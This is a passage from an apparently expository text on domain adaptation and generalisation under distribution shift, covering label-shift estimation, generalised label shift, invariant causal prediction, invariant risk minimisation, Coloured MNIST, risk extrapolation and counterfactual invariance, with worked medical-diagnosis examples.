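Bayes' rule corrects the probabilities by multiplying the old probability of each class by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For a patient with the sign, this gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for disease and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 for health, so the probability of disease is 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. For a patient without the sign, the probability of disease falls from 0.20 to 0.03. Both probabilities are below one half, so a classifier that minimises errors will now label every patient healthy. It will be right for 90% of patients, compared with 80% for the old rule, but it will miss everyone who is ill. A hospital would therefore want a threshold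 that reflects the harm of a missed diagnosis.

Epidemiologists described a forerunner of this method in 1966, in work on screening tests. Lipton and colleagues learned of it after submitting their paper, which mainly added an error analysis and evidence that the method works with neural networks and images.

### When is the estimate reliable?

Besides label shift, the method requires every target class to occur in the source data and the confusion matrix to be invertible. With two classes, invertibility means that the classifier predicts disease at different rates for ill and healthy people. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its predictions carry some information about each class.

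A matrix can be invertible and still be of little use. If the classifier flags a share a of ill people and a share b of healthy people, and flags a share r of the target patients, then

q = (r − b)/(a − b),

so any error in r is divided by a − b. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of r in our example is about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 points for q, which is acceptable. If the sign appeared in 52% of ill people and 48% of healthy people, one would have to divide by 0.04, and the standard error of q would be about 40 points. And this assumes that a and b are known exactly.

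Lipton and colleagues prove a general version. With s labelled source examples for the confusion matrix, t unlabelled target inputs and K classes, the squared error of the estimated weights is, with high probability and for large enough s, at most

(c/σ²) (‖β‖² log s / s + K log t / t).

Here c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero if the matrix is not invertible. σ is 0.3 in the original example and 0.02 with the weak sign, so the weak sign multiplies the factor 1/σ² by 225. The term ‖β‖² is large when a class is much more common in the target than in the source. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend training on equal numbers of each class if nothing is known about the target.

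Their algorithm does not correct the classifier if σ is below a chosen threshold. It also replaces negative weights, which sampling error can produce for rare classes, with zero, because a negative weight would make mistakes lower the training loss. If a rare class is never the top prediction, one can use average predicted probabilities instead of counts of predictions, or merge some classes.

In experiments on handwritten digits, the method's estimates improved faster with more data than those of an older kernel method, which could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. The experiments also included CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated shifts by resampling the classes, which guarantees that p(x|y) stays the same. They therefore test how well the estimator works when this assumption holds, but not whether it holds in practice.

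### Later estimators

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied expectation-maximisation (EM) to this problem in 2002. EM uses the classifier's probabilities, not only its top predictions. It starts from the source class frequencies, uses Bayes' rule to correct the probabilities for every target input, averages them to get a new estimate of the frequencies, and repeats. In our example the first estimate is 0.36, the same wrong answer that the covariate-shift weights gave. The next two are 0.27 and 0.22, and later ones approach 0.1.

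According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), earlier comparisons found that EM does significantly better than the confusion matrix if the probabilities are first calibrated, so that about 80% of patients given a probability of 0.8 are ill. The paper's own method, which updates the class frequencies incrementally, gave more accurate estimates than EM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

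*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports that a classifier's probabilities on CIFAR-10 were miscalibrated even without label shift, and that correcting them required rescaling their logarithms as well as shifting them by a constant for each class. β can be estimated from a confusion matrix without calibrated probabilities, but they are still needed when correcting the classifier's output by Bayes' rule.

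Class frequencies may also keep changing, as they do during an epidemic. Including older inputs when estimating the current frequencies then increases the sample size but can make the estimate out of date. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses this online version of the problem, still assuming that p(x|y) is fixed.

### When the classes also look different

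Under label shift, a sign rate of 0.26 means that a tenth of the patients are ill. Other shifts, such as the one caused by the weaker scanner in the earlier example, can produce the same rate.

| What changed | Share of patients who are ill | Sign in ill / healthy people | Probability of disease given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(y), with p(x\|y) fixed | 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.31 |
| p(x), with p(y\|x) fixed | 36% | 58% / 8% | 0.80 |
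| p(x\|y), with p(y) fixed | 50% | 42% / 10% | 0.81 |

If the scanner is to blame, the label-shift correction makes the predictions much worse.

One response is to assume a broader kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts in which p′(x, y)/p(x, y) is a function of x multiplied by a function of y. Label shift and covariate shift both satisfy this assumption, so it is too weak to determine the share of ill patients in our example, which could be either 10% or 36%.

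Label shift is partly testable when the input can take more than two values. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source inputs by the estimated β(y) and checking whether their distribution then matches that of the target inputs. With a yes-or-no sign, the two always match if the estimated frequency lies between 0 and 1. If the sign could be strong, weak or absent, a single unknown q would have to reproduce two independent rates, and a weaker scanner would usually cause a mismatch. A match doesn't prove label shift, because changes in how the classes appear can cancel out.

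### Letting each class move and stretch

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) allows p(x|y) to change, but only in restricted ways. It distinguishes target shift (its name for label shift), conditional shift, in which p(x|y) changes and p(y) does not, and generalised target shift, in which both change. Later work takes up the restriction to location-scale changes, in which every feature may be multiplied by one constant and shifted by another within each class. For example, a new scanner might make tumours 10% brighter and healthy tissue 5% brighter.

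One can adapt a classifier by finding class weights and location-scale changes that make the source inputs match the distribution of the target inputs, and then training on the transformed source data. Zhang and colleagues compare the distributions using kernel embeddings, which represent a distribution by the averages of many functions of the input. This avoids estimating a probability density in many dimensions.

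Even this restriction may not determine the answer. Suppose a measurement has a bell-shaped distribution of the same width in both classes, centred on 0 for healthy people and on 4 for ill people. At the new hospital, 90% of the measurements cluster around 1 and 10% around 5. Both classes could have moved up by 1, with 10% of the patients ill. Or the healthy measurements could have moved from 0 to 5 and the ill ones from 4 to 1, with 90% of the patients ill. Both explanations fit the new hospital's measurements perfectly. To choose between them, one must rule out changes that turn one class into another, or prefer small changes to large ones.

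### Keeping only the components that transfer

Zhang's group needed every feature to change in this simple way, which is a lot to ask of noisy data. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, look instead for a few linear combinations of the features, φ(x), for which p(φ(x)|y) is the same in both domains. They can't check this directly without target labels, so they choose φ and β together to satisfy

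Σ β(y) p(φ(x), y) = p′(φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the labels. The weighted source data then have the same distribution of φ(x) as the target data.

Many older methods leave out the weights and look for a φ with p(φ(x)) = p′(φ(x)). Gong and colleagues give a small example where this fails. Feature X₁ has the same distribution within each class in both domains, but the mean of feature X₂ in class 1 moves from 3 to 4. The share of class 1 also rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Without weights, the squared distance between source and target is 0.077 for X₁ and 0.024 for X₂, so a method that minimises it selects X₂, the feature that changed within a class. With weights, the distances are 0.0002 for X₁ and 0.064 for X₂, so the method correctly selects X₁.

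Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect match implies that p(φ(x)|y) is stable and β is correct, provided that the changes in different classes are linearly independent and so cannot cancel. To see why this condition is needed, suppose that half the patients are ill at both hospitals, but at the new one the sign appears in 70% of ill people instead of 80%, and in 30% of healthy people instead of 20%. Half of all patients still have the sign, so the match is perfect, yet the probability of disease given the sign has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. They argue that such cancellation is rare when Y causes X, because the classes would have to change in a coordinated way. This seems reasonable for features with many possible values, but cancellation is always possible with a yes-or-no sign.

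Their full method also allows location-scale changes in the chosen components and penalises large ones. It was more accurate than the unweighted method on eight of nine transfers between collections of object photographs. For example, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 94.3% on a transfer between two kinds of camera. In locating a device from WiFi signal strength, it placed 87.0% of test points within three metres of the truth when the device changed in one hallway, compared with 77.5% for the unweighted method and 60.0% without adaptation. But in the WiFi experiments, they tuned the methods' settings on a small part of the test domain, which is impossible without target labels. They also attribute most of the gains on real data to the location-scale changes, since the class frequencies differed little.

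Having several labelled source domains makes φ easier to find, because one can compare p(φ(x)|y) between them directly. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) treats this comparison as one of two baseline methods, the other being unweighted matching to the target. Direct comparison rules out cancellation among the source domains, but it requires assuming that whatever is stable across them is also stable in the target.

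### Generalised label shift

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to neural networks. A representation φ satisfies generalised label shift if p(φ(x)|y) is the same in source and target, even if p(x|y) is not. For instance, two collections of handwritten digits may have quite different images, but the contour of a 7 might look much the same in both. A constant φ also satisfies this condition, so φ must also allow accurate predictions.

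Tachet des Combes and colleagues start from a flaw in adversarial domain adaptation, where one network is trained to predict from φ(x) which domain an input came from, while φ is trained to make that impossible. If φ(x) carries no information about the domain, any classifier built on it predicts disease equally often in both domains. If half the source patients are ill and the classifier makes no mistakes on them, it will also call half the target patients ill. If only 10% of the target patients are ill, it must be wrong for at least 40% of them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the total error, which shows that aligning the domains better can force a larger error when the class frequencies differ.

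Under generalised label shift, the sum of the source and target error rates also has an upper bound, which is twice the classifier's highest error rate on any one class in the source. In our example, the original rule is wrong for 20% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, so the bound is 40%, which equals the sum of its error rates at the two hospitals.

To use this, they align the target with source data weighted by β(y). They estimate β from the confusion matrix. Instead of solving Aβ = r directly, they find the β that comes closest to solving it among those that have no negative weights and give target class frequencies that add up to 1. They update the weights after each pass through the data.

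This procedure is partly circular. The weights are correct if φ satisfies generalised label shift, but aligning the domains helps φ satisfy it only if the weights are correct. The theory resolves this circularity under a clustering condition, which requires φ to map each class to its own region, and to the same region in both domains. In practice, nothing guarantees that this condition holds. If the classifier makes no source errors and the domains have been aligned with the wrong weights, the confusion matrix gives those same wrong weights.

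Even so, the weights helped in the experiments. On 100 artificial tasks made by leaving out some examples of digits, the weighted version of a standard adversarial method beat the unweighted version every time, by an average of 6.6 percentage points. With the true weights the gain was 8.1 points, so errors in the estimated weights reduced it by only 1.5 points. On four standard image collections with fairly balanced classes, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.7 points. When the researchers discarded 70% of the source examples in half the classes, the gains rose to between 5.6 and 9.3 points.

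These figures are the best accuracies reached during training, and identifying them requires target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to the unweighted method, whose accuracy fell as training went on, but it probably makes the absolute accuracies optimistic for both versions.

### Using causes and effects together

As the earlier example of smoking showed, a change in the frequency of the disease may need no correction if the data include its causes as well as its effects. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, assume that the domain affects only the causes X_C, that these affect the label Y, and that Y affects the features X_E. Then

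p(y, x_E|x_C) = p(y|x_C) p(x_E|y)

is the same in every domain. They call a model of this distribution semi-generative because it describes how the effects arise but takes the causes as given.

As before, unlabelled patients can help because p(x_E|x_C) depends on both factors and can be estimated without diagnoses. In the smoking example, the sign appears in 50% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers. These two rates can't determine the four unknowns (the disease rate in each group, and the sign rate among ill and healthy people), but they rule out many combinations that a small labelled sample would leave open. The method therefore chooses the parameters that best fit the labelled source patients and the unlabelled target patients together, with λ setting the weight of the labelled data.

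On simulated data, this reduced the error rate by up to about 4 percentage points in a hard task and by a relative 30% or so in an easier one. On an artificial lung-cancer dataset with eight labelled patients, adding 256 unlabelled patients lowered the error from 23.2% to 20.8%. On real data, where the task was to predict protein levels in cells, the method did best with four labelled examples, but with 16 even ordinary regression did better. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that a hidden common cause violated their assumptions.

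The model assumes that p(x_E|y) is the same in both domains. A new scanner would change it, and the model would then be wrong in the target domain however many unlabelled patients were available. The paper suggests first finding a transformation of the effects that removes their dependence on the domain, but does not test this. The model also assumes that the causes influence the effects only through the label, whereas smoking can make people cough whether or not they have the disease.

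### When only new labels will do

Sometimes none of these restrictions is plausible, for example when a hospital has a different mix of patients, new scanners and its own staining procedure. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels, which should contain the true label with a chosen probability in every class. If the joint distribution can change without restriction, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs don't determine how the classifier's scores are distributed within each target class, so they can't show whether the sets achieve that probability.

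A sample of labelled target examples does determine it. With equal numbers from each of the K classes, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to K log K/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. If patients arrive in their natural mix, a rare disease increases the number needed, because doctors must diagnose many other patients before they find enough cases of it.

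## How does invariant risk minimisation look for a predictor that is optimal in every domain?

The transfer methods of the previous section adapt a classifier with data from the new hospital. In domain generalisation, engineers have no such data, so they can only compare the training hospitals and look for a relationship that holds in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation φ on which the same predictor w is optimal at every training hospital. The earlier methods that led up to IRM either test which features predict the label in the same way in every domain or learn a representation whose distribution is the same in every domain.

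### Invariant causal prediction

An intervention that leaves Y itself alone does not change the distribution of Y given all its direct causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this property in reverse, to find out which features are causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, requires no causal graph and no knowledge of what differs between the domains. A fast version for linear models works as follows:

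1. Take a subset of the features and fit one linear regression of Y on that subset to the pooled data.
2. Compare the residuals (the differences between Y and its prediction) across domains, and reject the subset if their mean or variance differs significantly.
3. Do this for every subset, and report the features that all the surviving subsets have in common.

For example, let X₁ be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the disease it causes, and X₂ the level of a marker that the disease releases into the blood, each measured as a deviation from its average. Severity equals exposure plus noise, the marker equals severity plus noise, and both noises have variance 1. Exposure has variance 1 at one hospital and 9 at the other.

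| Features used | Pooled prediction of Y | Residual variance at the two hospitals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 and 10 | Reject |
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 and 1 | Keep |
| X₂ | 0.86 X₂ | 0.78 and 0.94 | Reject, given enough data |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | Keep |

The two accepted subsets share only X₁, which is the only cause of Y. The method accepts the regression on both features because the marker responds to the disease in the same way at both hospitals. If a third hospital measured the marker with a different test, the method would reject that subset too.

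If each test wrongly rejects a correct subset at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it does, any features common to all the passing subsets are true causes. When the domains are similar, many subsets pass and they may have no feature in common, in which case the procedure identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues applied the method to gene-knockout experiments, among other data. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experiments with knockouts than in those without, which rules out the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W.

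The method has serious limits for image classification. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so 20 features give more than a million, and single pixels are not plausible causes of the label. The method is also unsuited to purely anticausal tasks, where no feature causes the label. The best it can do there is return an empty set, and if disease frequency differs between hospitals, its assumption that nothing has intervened on Y is false.

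### Matching the distribution of a representation

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, focused on the inputs. One of their examples is classifying blood cells by type. Each patient is a domain, and the mix of cells differs greatly between patients, but a cell's type is a largely stable function of its chemical attributes.

Their method, domain-invariant component analysis (DICA), projects the data onto a few dimensions. It represents the distribution of the projected inputs in domain e by its kernel embedding μₑ, and measures how much the m domains differ by

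(1/m) Σ ‖μₑ − μ̄‖²,

where μ̄ is the average embedding. With a suitable kernel, this quantity is zero only if all the distributions are identical. DICA looks for a projection that makes it small while keeping the information in X about Y. According to *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (2019), it was the first method to bring the idea of a shared subspace into domain generalisation. The adversarial training described in the previous section pursues the same goal with neural networks.

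Muandet and colleagues assume that p(y|x) is stable or varies smoothly with p(x). This is reasonable when the inputs determine the label, as they probably do for blood cells. In an anticausal task with changing class frequencies, p(φ(x)) should differ between domains if φ is useful for predicting the label, and forcing it to match causes the errors described in the previous section.

### An example that defeats the earlier methods

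Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced IRM with a small example that has the same causal chain as the one above:

X₁ := N₁, Y := X₁ + N₂, X₂ := Y + N₃.

N₃ still has variance 1, but N₁ and N₂ now both have variance σ², which is 10 in the first training domain and 20 in the second. In a new domain, σ² may be different, and X₁ and X₂ may change in any way.

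X₁ predicts Y with an error of variance σ², and X₂ predicts it with an error of variance 1. Least-squares regression on both features weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance, so X₁ gets the coefficient 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ gets σ²/(σ² + 1). These are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regression on X₂ alone gives the coefficient σ²/(σ² + ½), which also depends on the domain. Only regression on X₁ alone gives the same coefficient, 1, for every σ².

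The expected squared error of a rule that predicts aX₁ + bX₂ is

(1 − a − b)²σ² + (1 − b)²σ² + b²,

from which one can work out what each method chooses and how well its choice does in a new domain where σ² is only 0.1.

| Rule | a | b | Error at σ² = 10 | Error at σ² = 20 | Error at σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rule | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 |
| ERM, equal numbers from each domain | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
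| Worst-case training | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Linear marginal matching | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0.2 |

ERM minimises the average error, which is the same as solving the problem for σ² = 15. The resulting rule relies almost entirely on the marker X₂, and its error in the new domain is almost nine times that of the stable rule. If a laboratory changed its equipment and every marker reading rose by 100, ERM's predictions would be off by about 94, while the stable rule would be unaffected.

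Worst-case training minimises the larger of the two training errors. The larger error is always the one at σ² = 20, so the method finds the best rule for that domain and does not protect against unstable features. Some versions first subtract a baseline from each domain's error, so that a noisy domain does not dominate. With the variance of Y as the baseline, the domain with σ² = 10 becomes the worst one, and the method finds the best rule for that domain instead. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, worst-case training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training errors. Here every such average gives b a value between 0.91 and 0.95.

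Marginal matching instead fails because it requires the representation to have the same distribution in every domain. The variance of X₁ doubles from the first domain to the second, so the representation cannot contain X₁. The variance of any nonzero linear combination of X₁ and X₂ also grows with σ², so the only linear representation that matches is the one that is always zero.

Invariant causal prediction also gives the wrong answer, because it assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance in every domain. With 1,000 patients from each domain, its test would easily reject the correct subset {X₁}, whose residual variances are 10 and 20. For {X₂} and for both features together, the residual variances differ between domains by only 2% and 4%, so the test would usually keep both subsets. The method would name the marker as the cause.

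The stable rule has 10 to 20 times the training error of the rules that use the marker, so no method that selects rules by training error alone will choose it. Choosing it makes sense only if one expects the relationship between the marker and the disease to change in new domains.

### The definition of IRM

IRM looks for the φ and w that minimise

Σ Rₑ(w∘φ)

subject to the condition that, in every training domain e, no other predictor on φ has a lower risk than w:

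Rₑ(w∘φ) ≤ Rₑ(v∘φ) for every predictor v.

This is a bi-level problem, because checking the condition for one φ means solving a separate minimisation problem in each domain. Among the φ that satisfy the condition, minimising the summed error favours one that predicts well. In the example, a φ that discards all of x satisfies the condition, since 0 is the best constant prediction in both domains, but its total error is 60, compared with 30 for φ(x) = x₁.

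For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), the best possible prediction from φ(x) is the expected value of Y given φ(x). If w may be any function, a predictor that satisfies the condition therefore exists if and only if

Eₑ[Y | φ(X) = h]

is the same in all training domains, for every value h that occurs in all of them. If Y is 0 or 1, this expectation is p(y=1|φ(x)), and the condition is predictive invariance. If Y is a number, the condition is weaker, because only the mean of Y given φ(x) has to be stable. For this reason IRM can accept X₁ in the example, where the mean of Y given X₁ is always X₁ but the spread around it varies.

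IRM can discard only what varies between the training domains. If σ² were 10 in both, the regression on X₁ and X₂ together would be the same in both, and IRM would select it for its lower error. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, likewise relies on spurious correlations varying across the training domains.

A predictor that is invariant across all possible domains need not be the best one for the worst domain. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a sufficient condition for such a predictor to be optimal there. The distribution p(y|φ(x)) must be the same in every possible domain, and every domain must have a modified version, itself a possible domain, in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond φ(x). Their example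 is a photograph of a dog on grass. If a photographer can reproduce the same light and wind in a studio with an empty background, a predictor that uses only the animal's appearance can be optimal in the worst domain. If all possible photographs show animals in their natural habitats, a predictor that ignores the background always loses useful information. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the domains in which X₂ is a constant correspond to the studio.

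### From IRM to IRMv1

Solving the bi-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary minimisation problem, called IRMv1. The first step is to turn the condition into a penalty:

Σ [Rₑ(w∘φ) + λ D(w, φ, e)].

D measures how far w is from being optimal in domain e, and λ sets how much this matters compared with the error.

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the optimal predictor for domain e, but it behaves badly. Let φ(x) = (x₁, c·x₂) and let w give the first component weight 1 and the second weight 0. The number c controls how much of the marker gets into the representation, and c = 0 is the right answer. In the first domain, the optimal weights are 1/11 and 10/(11c), because a smaller c requires a larger weight to get the same use out of the marker. The squared distance is then

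(10/11)² (1 + 1/c²).

The penalty is 1.65 for c = 1, 83 for c = 0.1 and 8,265 for c = 0.01. At c = 0 it drops to zero, because the second component has vanished and its weight can be zero. Neural networks learn by taking small steps that reduce the objective, so this penalty would lead them away from the right answer.

The remedy is to check whether w is optimal without computing the optimum. For a linear w and squared error, w is optimal in domain e exactly when the vector Eₑ[φ(X)(Y − w·φ(X))] is zero. If a component were positive, slightly increasing the corresponding weight would reduce the error. The squared length of this vector can therefore serve as a penalty. In the example it is c²σ⁴, or 100c² in the first domain and 400c² in the second, which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

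One loophole remains. Multiplying φ by 0.01 and w by 100 leaves every prediction and every error unchanged, but it divides the penalty by 10,000, so training could remove the penalty without making the predictor any more stable. Fixing w closes the loophole. Nothing is lost by this, because φ can absorb any change to w. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors one can even fix w as the single number 1.0, so that φ(x) is itself the prediction. The result is IRMv1, which minimises

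Σ [Rₑ(φ) + λ (d/dw Rₑ(w·φ) at w = 1)²]

over φ alone. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in domain e. If it would, 1.0 is not the optimal w there.

The rule that ERM finds in the example has a derivative of +0.59 in the first domain and −0.59 in the second. Its predictions are too large in one domain and too small in the other. These errors cancel out in the pooled data but not in IRMv1, which squares the derivatives before adding them. Among the rules aX₁ + bX₂, only the stable rule and the rule that always predicts 0 have a derivative of zero in both domains, and the stable rule has the lower error.

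The IRMv1 objective is 30 for the stable rule and 1.9 + 0.69λ for the ERM rule, so the stable rule has the lower objective only if λ is above about 41. This threshold cannot be determined from the training error. The objective can also have several local minima, so the result may depend on where training starts.

IRMv1 is also a much weaker test than the original condition, because it compares a predictor only with rescaled versions of itself. Suppose φ(x) is 1 or 2 with equal probability. In one domain, the mean of Y is 1 where φ(x) = 1 and 2 where φ(x) = 2. In another, the means are 1.2 and 1.9. The predictions match the means in the first domain but not in the second, yet the derivative is zero in both because the two errors in the second cancel. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the error term to discourage such solutions, but they leave open which unstable predictors could still be chosen.

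They first tested IRMv1 on simulated data, replacing X₁ and X₂ with ten features each. In some versions they added a hidden common cause, or mixed the features so that no single input was purely stable or unstable. They trained on three domains and used one of these to choose λ. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions. Invariant causal prediction rarely gave weight to effects of the label, but it also rejected most of the true causes.

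### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They constructed each example in four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label y.
3. Flip y with probability pₑ to get the colour code z, where pₑ is 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
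4. Colour the digit red if z = 1 and green if z = 0.

The shape of the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. The colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The task thus has the structure of the earlier example, with the shape as a stable cause of the label and the colour as an unstable effect of it. The paper reported these accuracies, with standard deviations over ten runs:

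| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. If the two training domains are equally large, no rule based on colour and shape can be right for more than 85% of new images from them, so ERM's 87.4% suggests that it also memorised some of the random label flips. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test domain. It was still six points below the model that never saw colour, and its accuracy was four points lower in the test domain than in training, so it probably used colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues found that p(y|φ(x)) still differed somewhat between domains for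 extreme values of φ(x), and suspected that such values were too rare to estimate it well.

These results made IRM widely known, but they come from a task that suits it unusually well. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, but its correlation with the label differs in strength between them and reverses in the test domain. The frequencies of digits and labels are the same in every domain, so the task cannot show whether predictive or class-conditional invariance is the better goal. As Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, matching the distribution of φ(x) within each class could in principle solve it equally well. IRM has done less well on natural data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) in which IRM gained little over ERM.

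### Making the risks equal

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty. In Coloured MNIST, a rule based on shape is wrong for 25% of the images in both training domains, while a rule based on colour is wrong for 20% in one and 10% in the other. An unequal risk is therefore a sign of an unstable feature. The method, V-REx, minimises

Σ Rₑ(f) + β Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)),

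where β sets the weight of the variance. A large β can raise the error in the easier domains, since that is one way to make the risks equal.

The idea grew out of worst-case training, which considers every mixture of the training domains. Allowing negative weights in the mixture also prepares the predictor for larger shifts in the direction in which the training domains already differ. With two domains and a lowest weight of −1, for example, the objective is twice the larger risk minus the smaller one. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) point out that V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks, does not follow exactly from this reasoning. They show that penalising the standard deviation instead is equivalent to worst-case training with negative weights.

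V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test domain of Coloured MNIST, about the same as IRM, while ordinary worst-case training reached 22.3%. The paper marks some results in this comparison as tuned on the test domain, so they may be optimistic. V-REx did better than IRM on three variants in which the training domains also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour, but it was hard to tune on these variants. When the differences were large, V-REx beat random guessing with only 2.0% to 23.7% of the randomly chosen settings, depending on the variant, and IRM did so with none of them.

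Equal risks are a misleading goal when some domains are noisier than others. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the stable rule has risks of 10 and 20. The rule that predicts Y as equal to the marker X₂ has a risk of exactly 1 in both training domains, so V-REx selects it when β is large. Simulations in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* confirm that V-REx performs poorly when the noise in Y varies between domains, while IRM succeeds. Hospitals could easily differ in this way, for instance if one records its diagnoses less carefully.

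## Which kind of invariance is right when the label causes the features?

In a purely anticausal task, no feature causes the label, so invariant causal prediction can at best return an empty set. Any predictor restricted to causes therefore has no inputs and can only give every patient the same probability.

The restriction is this severe because it guards against arbitrary interventions on anything except the label. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* allows a smaller set of shifts, under which a predictor can safely use some effects of the label. Existing methods try to separate these effects from the unstable ones by requiring one of three distributions to be the same in every domain: the distribution of φ(X), the distribution of φ(X) within each class, or the distribution of the label given φ(X). These requirements conflict when class frequencies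 change, so one has to choose among them.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, started from a common way of testing text classifiers, which is to change a detail that should not matter and see whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review should not affect the predicted sentiment. Let Z be the unstable factor, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had been the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1,

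f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

If Z is the lighting in the room, X(on) and X(off) are photographs of the same eye at the same moment with the lights on and off, and an invariant predictor gives both the same score. Normally only one of the photographs exists, so nobody can check directly whether the scores match.

The invariant part of the input, X_inv, contains everything in X that Z does not affect. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it is a function of X_inv. In the tumour example, X_inv includes the cell structure but not the colour of the stain.

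Some of what remains may depend on both Z and the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting a film's rating from a review, with genre as Z. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, his name helps predict the rating only when combined with the genre. A counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore such information even if it would help in every domain. The association between Y and Z is purely spurious if the rest of X adds nothing about the label once X_inv and Z are known.

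Counterfactual invariance has a testable consequence when Z is recorded. In an anticausal task, f(X) must be independent of Z given Y. If the features instead cause the label, and Y and Z are associated only through a hidden common cause, f(X) must be independent of Z without conditioning on Y.

Veitch and colleagues trained text classifiers on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating either class-conditional or unconditional invariance. In one anticausal task, Z was artificial and encoded in words such as "the". They changed Z and counted how often the predicted label changed. The class-conditional penalty reduced this to 1.4% of reviews, and the unconditional one to 2.8% at best. In a second anticausal task, the classifier had to recognise reviews of clothing, and Z was the reviewer's sentiment. Here the unconditional penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than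 it was with no penalty.

### When only a hidden confounder changes

Often nobody has recorded Z, or even knows what it is. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) therefore asked what one can learn from several domains without observing Z. Their main example is a system that screened for diabetic retinopathy at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its accuracy differed between clinics, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

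In their model, Z affects X but not Y, and a hidden confounder U influences both Z and Y. For instance, U could be the patient's age, if older patients are more often ill and nurses more often leave the light on for them. The domains differ only in the distribution of U:

pₑ(x, y) = Σ pₑ(u) p(x, y|u),

where the sum runs over the values of U. A clinic with more old patients then has a different association between lighting and disease, although every mechanism is the same. U must not confound the relationship between X_inv and Y, so age may not alter how the disease damages the retina.

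Wang and Veitch prove that every set of domains that fits this model belongs to one of three families of causal graph.

| Family | Main arrows | Example | Property of a counterfactually invariant φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | U → Y → X_inv | Diagnosing retinopathy from a photograph | φ(X) ⊥ E \| Y |
| Confounded outcome | X_inv → Y ← U | Predicting from a review's text whether readers will call it helpful | φ(X) ⊥ E |
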